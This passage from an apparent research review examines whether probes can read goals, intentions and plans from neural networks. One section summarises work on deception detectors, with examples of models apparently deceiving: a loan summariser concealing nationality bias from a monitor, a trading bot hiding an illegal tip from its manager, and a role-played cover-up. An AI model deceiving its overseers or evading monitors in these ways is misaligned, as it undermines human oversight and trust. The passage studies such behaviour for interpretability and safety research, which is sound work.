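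Kwon used 60 objects and eight phrasings of each wish, recorded the activation just before the model began its reply, and tested each probe on a phrasing left out of its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, a linear probe at layer 24 identified the sender's wish with 100% accuracy, while a classifier based on word counts reached 48%. The requests for evaluation were more explicit than the wishes for recognition, so the probe might have detected only whether the sender made a request. Kwon therefore tried a variant in which both kinds of sender made a request. Probes on four models still scored 90–100%, compared with 69% for word counts. When the sender only implied the wish, for example by remarking that the object was a birthday present or would go into a portfolio, probes on six models scored 87–95%. Word counts reached 65%, so vocabulary may explain part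 of that result.

The probes identified the sender's wish more reliably than the models acted on it. Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the senders who hoped for recognition. In the main test, probes reached 100% accuracy on all six models, but three models respected the wish for recognition in only 57–65% of cases, and the other three in 82–93%. The probes were equally accurate whether or not the model acted on the sender's goal, so they cannot have been reading what the model itself was trying to do.

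Kwon also steered Qwen2.5-3B with a vector from a probe at a later layer. This raised the share of senders wanting recognition whose wish the model respected from 65% to 98%. On one of the Qwen models, however, the same kind of steering cut the share of senders who got the feedback they had asked for from 77% to 7%. The vector seems to have pushed the model towards one kind of reply rather than making it adopt each sender's goal.

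An experimenter can test for ownership with another balanced design, which adds a guard to the grid and combines each goal of the agent (key or exit) equally often with each goal of the guard. A probe that has learned to read the guard's goal then predicts the agent's goal with 50% accuracy.

### Commitment and reasons for acting

The philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account of commitment, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argues that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone may want both to go to a concert and to stay at home. Once they intend to go, they normally stop weighing the two unless something important changes. They work out how to get there and turn down plans that would clash with the concert.

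Commitment of this kind extends over time, so a single snapshot of the activations can't establish it. Suppose a second exit opens when the agent is halfway to the first, and switching would save one step. An agent that recalculates the best route at every move will switch, while a committed agent may carry on because the gain is too small to make it reconsider. A readout of intentions in Bratman's sense would have to stay stable when small gains like this appear and change when the route becomes impossible. It should also help predict which options the agent no longer considers.

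Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define something narrower, the intention behind a single decision. Informally, an agent that takes action a intends to cause outcome o if some other action a′ would be just as good for the agent once a′ was also guaranteed to cause o. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to collect the money. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

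The definition distinguishes between two agents in the grid that both fetch the key and thereby open the door. Suppose each agent loses 1 point per step. The first agent gains 10 points for leaving by the exit, which takes 8 steps if it fetches the key first, so it ends with 2 points. Walking straight to the exit would take only 4 steps, but the door would be shut and the agent would end with −4 points. If the door were guaranteed to open on that route too, the agent would end with 6 points. Since 6 is at least as good as 2, the agent intended to open the door when it fetched the key. The second agent gains 10 points for holding the key, which it reaches in 3 steps, so it ends with 7 points. Walking straight to the exit would leave it with −4 points whether or not the door opened, so for this agent the open door is a side effect.

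Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the consequences as the agent sees them. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian turns out to be his uncle, but Louis did not intend to kill him in this way. They also refine the definition of intention for agents who act for several reasons, none of which would be sufficient alone.

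A readout of intention in this sense has to distinguish the two agents at the first step, when both are walking towards the key, and track how each agent's choice would change if the door were open anyway. Ward and colleagues also offer a purely behavioural version of the definition. An experimenter could use it to label examples for a probe by opening the door and watching what the agent does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it adapts its behaviour perfectly to such changes, but many trained networks don't meet this condition. An agent that never met an open door in training may fetch the key out of habit, and would then get the wrong label even though its goal was to leave.

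### Covert intentions in human brains

Neuroscientists tried to decode intentions long before anyone probed language models for them. The best-known experiment is by Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*. Each of the eight participants lay in a brain scanner. When the word "select" appeared at the start of a trial, they secretly chose whether to add or subtract. They kept the choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds before two numbers appeared. Two seconds later, they saw four possible answers, including the correct sum and difference. Their answer showed which task they had chosen.

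Haynes and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels. At each location in the prefrontal cortex, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two intentions apart from the activity of the surrounding cluster of voxels. They used seven scanning runs of 32 trials each for training and an eighth for testing. The highest accuracy, 71% compared with 50% for guessing, came from the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface near the front of the brain. Average activity there was the same for both intentions, so the difference was in the pattern across voxels. Once the calculation began, accuracy in this region fell to chance and a region further back became informative.

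For each run, Haynes and colleagues estimated one pattern for all the additions and one for all the subtractions, and the 71% is the classifier's accuracy at sorting these patterns, not single decisions. It is also the best result from many locations, which tends to make it too high. *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007), a popular account from the Max Planck Society, mentions neither point. It also quotes Haynes as confirming that freely chosen and instructed plans are stored in different places, although the experiment contained no instructed choices. In the paper, Haynes and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

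The experiment is valuable because participants chose the task freely and in secret. The screen was the same in both conditions during the delay, so the information about the task must have come from the participants, not the stimulus. Participants also could not prepare a finger movement, because the answers appeared in random places. But the classifier might have detected that someone was thinking about addition rather than that they were committed to doing it, because the two always occurred together.

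A later brain-imaging study, *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, suggests that such patterns depend on the situation. A classifier trained on people who had one reason for an action also worked when they had another reason, but failed when the context changed. In Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes cautioned that the method could not lead to a general mind-reading device because it first needs examples of each kind of thought. Probes with a fixed list of goals have the same limitation.

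A language model with a fixed prompt has no exact counterpart to the secret choice, because its activations depend only on the prompt and the parameters. If a researcher asks a model a hundred times to choose secretly between adding and subtracting, the activations before the first word of the reply are the same each time, apart from possible rounding differences, so a probe has nothing to tell apart. The replies may still differ, because models usually select each word by a random draw from the probabilities they have computed. But the draw happens after the network has computed its activations, and the selected word then becomes part of the input for the next step, where anyone can read it.

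A language model's input and weights determine its activations, so a researcher has to change the prompt or the model to obtain two different intentions. The probe may then detect that change instead of the intention. The brain may also be deterministic, but no experimenter can return it to the same state or know everything that influenced a choice. The closest equivalent with a language model would be to vary details that have no obvious bearing on the choice, such as the wording of an earlier question, and compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the input.

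### Where the labels come from

A probe learns whatever in the activations best predicts its labels, and researchers can label a goal in several ways. Suppose they have trained an agent to collect keys, but the prompt for one episode tells it to leave by the exit. The agent writes that it needs the key to open the door, walks to the key and stays there until time runs out. Its behaviour and training objective suggest the label "key", while the prompt suggests "exit". A judge who reads the agent's written reasoning would probably also choose "exit".

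A probe trained on labels from executed behaviour, as in the Sokoban studies, learns to predict what the agent will do. This works for a plan the agent carries out, but less well for a goal it fails to reach. If an agent heading for the exit predictably gets stuck beside the key, the probe learns to output "key" as the goal in those episodes, even though the agent's goal is the exit.

Labels from the prompt make the probe learn what someone asked for. The probe may pick up traces of the instruction itself, which are present even if the model does little about it. Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models pursue an assigned goal with the ratio

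goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R* is the result the model would get if it fully used the skills it shows on separate subtasks. If random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, the model's skills would allow 18 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm, the ratio (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀) is 0.5. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on block-building tasks in spring 2025. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they measured the blocks too few times. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that the label "the model's goal is to build the highest tower" can be only partly true, even of a model that was given exactly this instruction.

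Researchers can also train copies of a model on different objectives and label each activation with the objective of the copy that produced it. These models are useful for testing methods that search for objectives a model does not state. However, a probe can predict the label from any difference between the copies, including a change in writing style caused incidentally by the training.

A probe trained on labels from a judge, whether a person or a language model, learns to detect whatever convinces the judge. If the judge relies on the model's written reasoning, it will label a goal as present when the model states it. The probe may then detect such statements and miss the same goal in a model that doesn't mention it.

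### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that all the available sources of labels are inadequate for strategic deception, an especially important intention. They define it as systematically trying to make someone else believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. Measuring how well a detector works requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and they argue that such examples are lacking.

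It can be difficult to tell a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may be misleading its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, an experimenter could check whether the dog gives up when the owner looks sceptical. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been concealing its reasons on purpose, or it might equally have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants.

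Role-play causes a second difficulty, because a model that seems to be deceiving someone may instead be writing the part it was given. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, which the benchmark would label dishonest. But the model also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze between the lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. They have similar doubts about a popular test in which a model plays a trading bot, acts on an illegal tip and then hides the tip from its manager.

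In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, claims that the correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it did so to obstruct the user. A model trying to deceive the user would probably not have added this explanation.

A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a false statement is no longer a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning. The effect disappeared when they told it to pretend to be Qwen or gave it a much less plausible identity. They conclude that the original prompt changed the model's belief about itself. The comparison supports this but does not prove it, because a model that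 was lying consistently would also keep to the false identity.

Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. Someone studying an animal can usually assume a desire such as hunger and infer the animal's beliefs from its behaviour. This is harder with a language model because its desires and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same text.

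Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. These are easier to produce, but researchers still have to know what the model believes, and fiction causes the same trouble as before. Another is to rely on the model's written reasoning, which is usually unambiguous when it states an intention to deceive. But this labels deception as honest whenever the written reasoning doesn't mention it, so researchers couldn't tell whether the detector works on those cases. A third is to train a chosen belief into the model with invented documents, but the training sometimes fails, and checking whether it worked again requires knowing what the model believes.

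Researchers could also study deception where it arises naturally, especially in agents whose actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but expect many competing explanations for each case. They accept that a detector trained on simple cases might happen to work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody could demonstrate this without good examples, and that a company is unlikely to halt a deployment because of a detector with no record of success.

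The argument is convincing for conversations, where almost everything depends on what the model believes about a text. It is weaker for an agent in a grid, because an experimenter can open the door, move the key and repeat the test thousands of times. Such tests provide the kind of counterfactual evidence that Smith and colleagues ask for.

Even with perfect labels, a probe might not be able to detect a model's goals or deception. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict the system's behaviour. For example, a chess program that searches through moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can predict this, even if no component of the program represents such attacks. If a model's goals or deception were like this, they would be real by this definition,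 but a probe would have no consistent pattern in the activations to find.

### Goals that the training data cannot separate

The training objective can be an unreliable source of labels for an agent's goals, even though researchers choose the reward themselves. Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

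The coin is at the right end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "reach the right end" earn the same reward, and the reward cannot determine which goal the agent acquires. A probe trained on activations from those levels has the same problem. A researcher could label the same examples "goal: coin" or "goal: right end", and a perfect score would fit both descriptions. Only levels with the coin somewhere else can separate the two goals, so adding more levels of the same kind would not help.

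Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents pursue when their training leaves the goal open. Their agents learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 others trained on one object and then a second. Brown and Young put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape absent from training, and tested all 276 pairs in 100 episodes each.

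The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although their training didn't require this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used a softmax function to turn the scores of the two objects in a maze into probabilities. If one object scores a point higher than the other, the agent should choose it about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

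Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, so an agent trained to find a red cross tended to pursue crosses more than red things. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new one less. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross acquires little preference for black. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

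For these agents, the name of the last training object is a poor label for the goal. Two agents with the same final objective can have different preferences because they began differently, and each agent's preferences are graded across many objects. Brown and Young's scores would make better labels for a probe, because they predict choices in mazes not seen in training. However, the scores are based only on behaviour, so it is still unknown whether anything in the networks' activations corresponds to them.

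## Does the information come from the network or from the probe?

Even with good labels, a probe may predict an agent's behaviour by computing it from other information in the activations instead of reading a plan. Suppose an agent in a maze follows a fixed rule of walking right until a wall blocks the way, then turning down. Its activations represent its position and the walls, but nothing about later moves. A probe trained on enough of its runs could learn the rule, apply it ten times in a row to the position and walls, and predict the next ten moves very accurately, even though the agent has no plan.

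The same can happen with any deterministic network. The input and the parameters determine everything the network computes, so if the activations preserve the input, a probe could in principle calculate what the network will do.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts to a transformer almost never produce the same activation at the last token. The distance between the two activations is a smooth function of the network's parameters, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set. Some parameters do separate the two prompts, so randomly chosen starting parameters have probability zero of giving them the same activation, and training preserves this. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth components, but billions of comparisons on six real models also found no two prompts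 with the same activation. Given the activations at every position, the paper's algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time by trying tokens from the vocabulary until the activation matches.

A probe of unlimited power could reconstruct the prompt, run its own copy of the network and report what the network does next. It would succeed at every layer, including the first, so its success would not be evidence of a plan. Real probes are far weaker. In all three models in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead in ordinary text no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A high score from a weak probe is therefore informative, but researchers need several controls to determine what it is evidence of.

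### Baselines that see only the input

The input baseline in the Sokoban study was a probe on the picture of the board. For text, the usual choice is a bag-of-words classifier, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes step by step. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is based on how often the word occurs in the prompt, scaled down for words that occur in most prompts. A linear classifier then learns one weight per word. This is the same kind of model as a linear probe, but it uses word counts instead of activations.

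*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common answer. Suppose 70% of episodes have the goal "leave", and a text classifier identifies the goal correctly in 85% of all episodes and a probe in 88%. The probe is then 3 percentage points more accurate than the text classifier, although it is 38 points more accurate than a coin toss.

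This control can change the interpretation of a result. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested whether a model's decision to intervene was decodable before it had written any reasoning. The probes beat the bag-of-words classifier only modestly, so most of what they predicted was predictable from the prompt's vocabulary. After the model had written its reasoning, the probes beat the classifier by a substantial margin. But the classifier was meant to measure what the prompt contains, and by then the input also included the written reasoning, so the probe may have detected a decision that the model had already written down.

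Comparing a probe with a bag-of-words classifier can rule out vocabulary as the explanation for the probe's accuracy, but little else. The classifier ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the key is behind the door" from "the door is behind the key", and a probe may beat it merely because the network represents the sentence's meaning. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors for the tokens before the network processes them, but averaging also discards word order.

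A second language model makes a tougher baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes to predict which prompts would derail a model with 70 billion parameters, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each answer) of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a model with one billion parameters that never derailed in this way, because the prompts that derailed the large model were more ambiguous and both models represented the ambiguity. Only the difference between the two scores can be specific to the large model, and some of it may arise because the large model represents the prompt more accurately.

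Subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's can also hide what the activations add. If both are right in 80% of cases, the difference is zero, even though they may be right in different cases. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore gives one probe the baseline and the activations together, gives another the baseline alone, and subtracts the second probe's score from the first's.

### Untrained networks

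A researcher can train the same probe on a network with random parameters. If the probe scores as well there, the architecture and the probe are enough to produce the result without anything the network learned. The look-ahead probe for chess scored much higher on the trained network than on a random one.

The margin between trained and untrained networks can be much smaller. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used linear probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer that received the same word vectors. An untrained layer still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector. The mixing is random but fixed, so a probe with enough examples can learn to undo it.

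When a probe does much better on the trained network than on an untrained one, training must have made the target easier to read. The network may have learned to plan, or it may have learned to represent doors, keys and walls in a form from which the probe can compute the target.

### New levels and new wording

Tests on new levels, mazes or phrasings reveal when a probe has memorised its training examples. Sion trained some probes to name particular states in a small text-based world. They were right 80–93% of the time on the training worlds and 24–31% on new ones, where guessing gives 17%. Sion kept all 16 variants of a world together in either the training set or the test set, as should be done with the steps of an episode.

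The baseline can also do poorly on new wording. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier trained on word statistics from synthetic examples did significantly worse than an activation probe on the evaluation datasets.

The choice of layer needs the same care. If a researcher tests sixty layers and reports the best score on the test set, that score will be partly due to luck. *Why2Speak* selects the layer using the training data and keeps the held-out data for the final score only.

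Testing a probe on held-out levels rules out memorisation of particular cases, but the probe could still have learned a general rule itself instead of reading the information from the network. The probe for the rule-following agent, for example, would pass this test on every new maze.

### Control tasks with random labels

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a task for which the network had no reason to prepare. They assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. "Dog" might always have tag 17 and "run" tag 4, whatever the sentence. A probe can succeed at this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then define

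selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. It could have reached its 97.3% largely by memorising words, so the score is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on the real task and makes the score more informative. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most common way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

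When the target is a goal or a plan, the random labels have to depend on something that recurs in both the training and the test data, such as the agent's square or the number of steps taken. Random labels can be assigned to words because common words occur in both sets, but a test maze should be new. If each maze had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new mazes, and every probe would look selective.

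*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

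Selectivity does not isolate the probe as cleanly as its definition suggests, because accuracy on random tags also depends on the network. With the same linear probe, that accuracy was 75.7% on the untrained layer, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Part-of-speech accuracy is also lower on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit from easier access to the identity of the word. Low selectivity can therefore come from activations that make words easy to identify, as well as from a probe that is good at memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method for a similar reason, after its probe reached 74.48% on random tags although other tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective.

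### The case for powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the assumption behind all this, that a simple probe is better than a complex one. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring how much information the activations R contain about the target T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. With two equally likely goals, H(T) is 1 bit. If a probe reduces the uncertainty to 0.3 bits, the activations contain at least 0.7 bits about the goal. If a more complex probe reduces it to 0.1 bits, they contain at least 0.9. Apart from sampling error, a probe can underestimate the information but not overestimate it, so the best estimate comes from the probe that leaves the least uncertainty,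 however large that probe is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that reads the goal and one that has learned to work it out.

They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorisation. This objection is fair for parts of speech but matters less for goals, since a probe that has memorised which goal goes with which maze cannot use that to identify the goal in a new maze.

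The main argument is valid, but Pimentel and colleagues themselves show that it has an awkward consequence. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the target as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about the network. For an agent, it would measure how far the starting situation determines the agent's behaviour.

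Their experiments with BERT, a language model, show how far real probes are from this ideal. The uncertainty about English parts of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits, and the best probe on word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence left 0.39. In six of the eleven languages, the probe on BERT did worse than the one on word vectors. That would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The activations contained the information, but the probes could not learn to extract it from the data available. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should concentrate on how easy information is to extract, but they do not define ease of extraction.

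For plans, ease of extraction is the quantity of interest anyway. A plan can guide the next move only if the layers that follow can use it, and they perform a limited number of operations. If extracting a route from the activations takes a program that can solve Sokoban, the route does not help the network to choose its move. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that depends on the reader. For a family V of permitted probes,

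I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V is the lowest uncertainty that any probe in the family can reach. Computation cannot create information in the ordinary sense, but it can create usable information. A network that works out a route and stores it along a few directions has made the route available to linear probes, though the route already followed from the board.

The argument for using a linear probe is that it resembles the first step of later layers. The resemblance is rough, and only intervening on the activations can establish whether the network uses the information the probe extracts.

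### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020) measure ease of extraction with a single number in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations from 1,000 episodes, but only Alice has the labels, which say whether the goal was "key" or "exit". She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she needs one bit per label, or 1,000 bits.

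In online coding, the sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a confident correct prediction takes few bits. They retrain the probe after each block until all the labels have been sent.

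Suppose the goal lies along one clear direction, and after 100 episodes the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Each of the remaining 900 labels then takes about 0.152 bits to encode, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.152 ≈ 237 bits. If the goal is encoded in such a complicated way that the probe is useless until it has trained on 500 episodes, and it then reaches 0.9, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs far more data.

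A variational code includes the probe's weights in the message, so a complicated probe takes more bits to send than a simple one. The two codes gave similar results for ELMo. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags of Hewitt and Liang (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). The order reversed under the online code, which needed fewer bits for the real tags (173,000) than for the random ones (302,000). The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. From two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, while description length always ranked them correctly.

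Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for the random version, but the random version's online code was 53% longer.

Description length is a better measure than accuracy for comparing layers or networks, but it cannot replace the input baseline. If the prompt contains the sentence "your goal is the exit", the description length will be small whether or not the model pursues that goal.

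### A probe for routes not taken

Sion's *Before the Choice*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, ran into several of these problems in turn. Each of its worlds is a text that lists rules leading from one named state to another. Actions A and B open separate branches that end in rewards, and the model must give the letter of the better branch. Sion screened four models and kept Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. In a later check, it answered correctly in all 60 two-step worlds and in 48 of 60 four-step worlds.

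The original target was the last state on the branch that the model rejects. In all 300 pilot worlds, this state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a decoder could find it by comparing numbers. Sion replaced it with the state two steps along the rejected branch, which the probe had to pick from six candidates. Each world was paired with a version whose rejected branch was changed, and the probe had to be right in both. Independent guesses would be right in both worlds for 1 in 36 pairs (0.028).

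Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and opened the test data once. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's own choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

The failure came largely from the probe. It compared the activation just before the answer with one vector for each candidate, built from the embeddings of the candidate's name without any context. With these vectors, it could not reliably identify even the states on the chosen branch that the prompt explicitly mentions. Sion then used the activations where the prompt mentions each name instead, which raised the score to about 0.69 in exploratory tests on other data.

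The improved score could have come from elimination. Only two states lie two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a decoder that recognises the chosen state can name the rejected one. Sion built a decoder that worked this way, and it scored 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe that decoded the rejected state directly. More data could not have fixed this, because in this design the choice determines the target.

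In the redesigned worlds, the rejected branch forks into two states, Vil and Tam. In one world, Vil leads to a reward and Tam to a dead end, and in the partner world they swap roles. The choice and the chosen branch stay the same. Both forks have the same length because in earlier drafts the number of times a name occurred revealed the answer. The prompt mentions Vil and Tam before the rules that change. Since an activation can reflect only the text up to its own position, their vectors are identical in both worlds.

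A decoder g that receives only the model's choice a and the vectors v and t for Vil and Tam must therefore give the same answer, g(a, v, t), in both worlds. The correct answer differs between the worlds, so the decoder can be right in at most one of them, and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. A decoder that guesses at random, answering Vil with probability q and Tam otherwise, also has an expected accuracy of (q + (1 − q))/2 = 50%.

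The probe also receives the activation just before the answer, which can reflect the changed rules, so any real accuracy above 50% must depend on that activation. Such accuracy would still not show that the model had traced the rejected route. The activation might contain some information about the rules, from which the probe computes the answer, or the model might have worked backwards from the rewards.

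For the new design, Sion first planned to measure how often the probe was right in both worlds of a pair and compare that rate with 25%. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, and assigns them at random, gets both right half the time. In simulations, such a decoder passed the planned test every time. Sion instead measured accuracy in single worlds, compared it with 50%, and treated each group of related worlds as one unit, which reduced the false alarm rate to about 2%.

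Sion also tested the probe on an easier target before looking for the rejected route. In the first attempt, the probe identified the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, with only 39.9% accuracy. This was well below the 80% threshold set in advance, so the result for the rejected branch (0.479) was uninterpretable. With more data and a different layer, the probe identified that state with 88.6% accuracy and the continuation of the chosen branch with 75.6% accuracy. It scored 0.521 on the rejected branch, with a p-value of 0.18, meaning that a probe with no information would score at least this high about 18% of the time.

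The model may still represent the rejected route despite this null result. The 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect remains possible. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of worlds would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.02 observed, and did not run it. The successful checks concerned the chosen branch, and Sion picked the layer because the probe could name a state on that branch there. Information about the rejected branch may be at another layer or token, or in a form that this probe cannot read. The same kind of probe reached 0.703 when the changed rules came before the names, which allowed the vectors for Vil and Tam to differ between the worlds. A decoder that used only those vectors scored 0.445, so the activation before the answer seems to have contributed, although Sion made this comparison after seeing the data.

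## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can beat every baseline and still recover information that the network does not use. Even when the network uses the information, later layers may read it along a different direction from the probe's. To test whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and observe the network's behaviour, though these experiments can also mislead, for different reasons.

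### Probe weights and the units that carry the signal

Suppose unit 1 of the robot network carries a signal s, which is 1 when the goal is the left exit and −1 when it is the right exit. Unit 1 also carries a disturbance d, which depends on the brightness of the room and is unrelated to the goal. Unit 2 carries only d.

unit 1 = s + d, unit 2 = d, so unit 1 − unit 2 = s.

The best linear probe has weights 1 and −1. These are equal in size, although unit 2 contains no information about the goal and only cancels the brightness.

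Suppose also that later layers read only unit 1, and turn the robot left if it is positive and right if it is negative. In one run the goal is the right exit and d is 0.9, so unit 1 is −0.1, unit 2 is 0.9 and the probe's score is −1. If an experimenter sets unit 2 to zero, the score shrinks to −0.1, which only weakly indicates the right exit, but the robot still turns right because unit 1 has not changed. An experimenter who looked only at the probe's score would think they had nearly removed the goal.

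Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the same problem in brain recordings, with the heartbeat as the disturbance. In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ on average only in channel 1. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 has a correlation of only 0.04. The best weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0.92, but it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The researchers warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

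Haufe and colleagues distinguish the probe's weights, which they call a filter, from the activation pattern, which shows how strongly each unit reflects the signal. For a probe with a single score w·h, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·h),

where Σ is the table of covariances between units. Up to scaling, each entry of a is the covariance of one unit with the probe's score. Unit 2 does not vary with s, so the pattern in the robot example is (1, 0). Neuroscientists still use this correction, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

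For a yes-or-no target, the two usual steering vectors are the probe's weights, which are a filter, and the difference between the average activations for the two answers. If the probe is fitted by least squares, that difference is proportional to the pattern, so the two vectors can point in quite different directions. Neither shows what the network uses, because a unit may reflect the goal perfectly without any later layer using it.

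### What steering can show

If a later layer reads the weighted sum r·h, adding αv to the activation changes that sum by α(r·v). Steering therefore has some effect whenever v overlaps with r, and a large α can make up for a small overlap. In the robot example, adding α times the probe's weights raises the probe's score by 2α and unit 1 by α. A positive α can therefore turn the robot left, even though half of the change in the score comes from a unit that nothing reads. With the weights (1, 2) from the brain example, only a fifth of the change would come from the channel that carries the signal.

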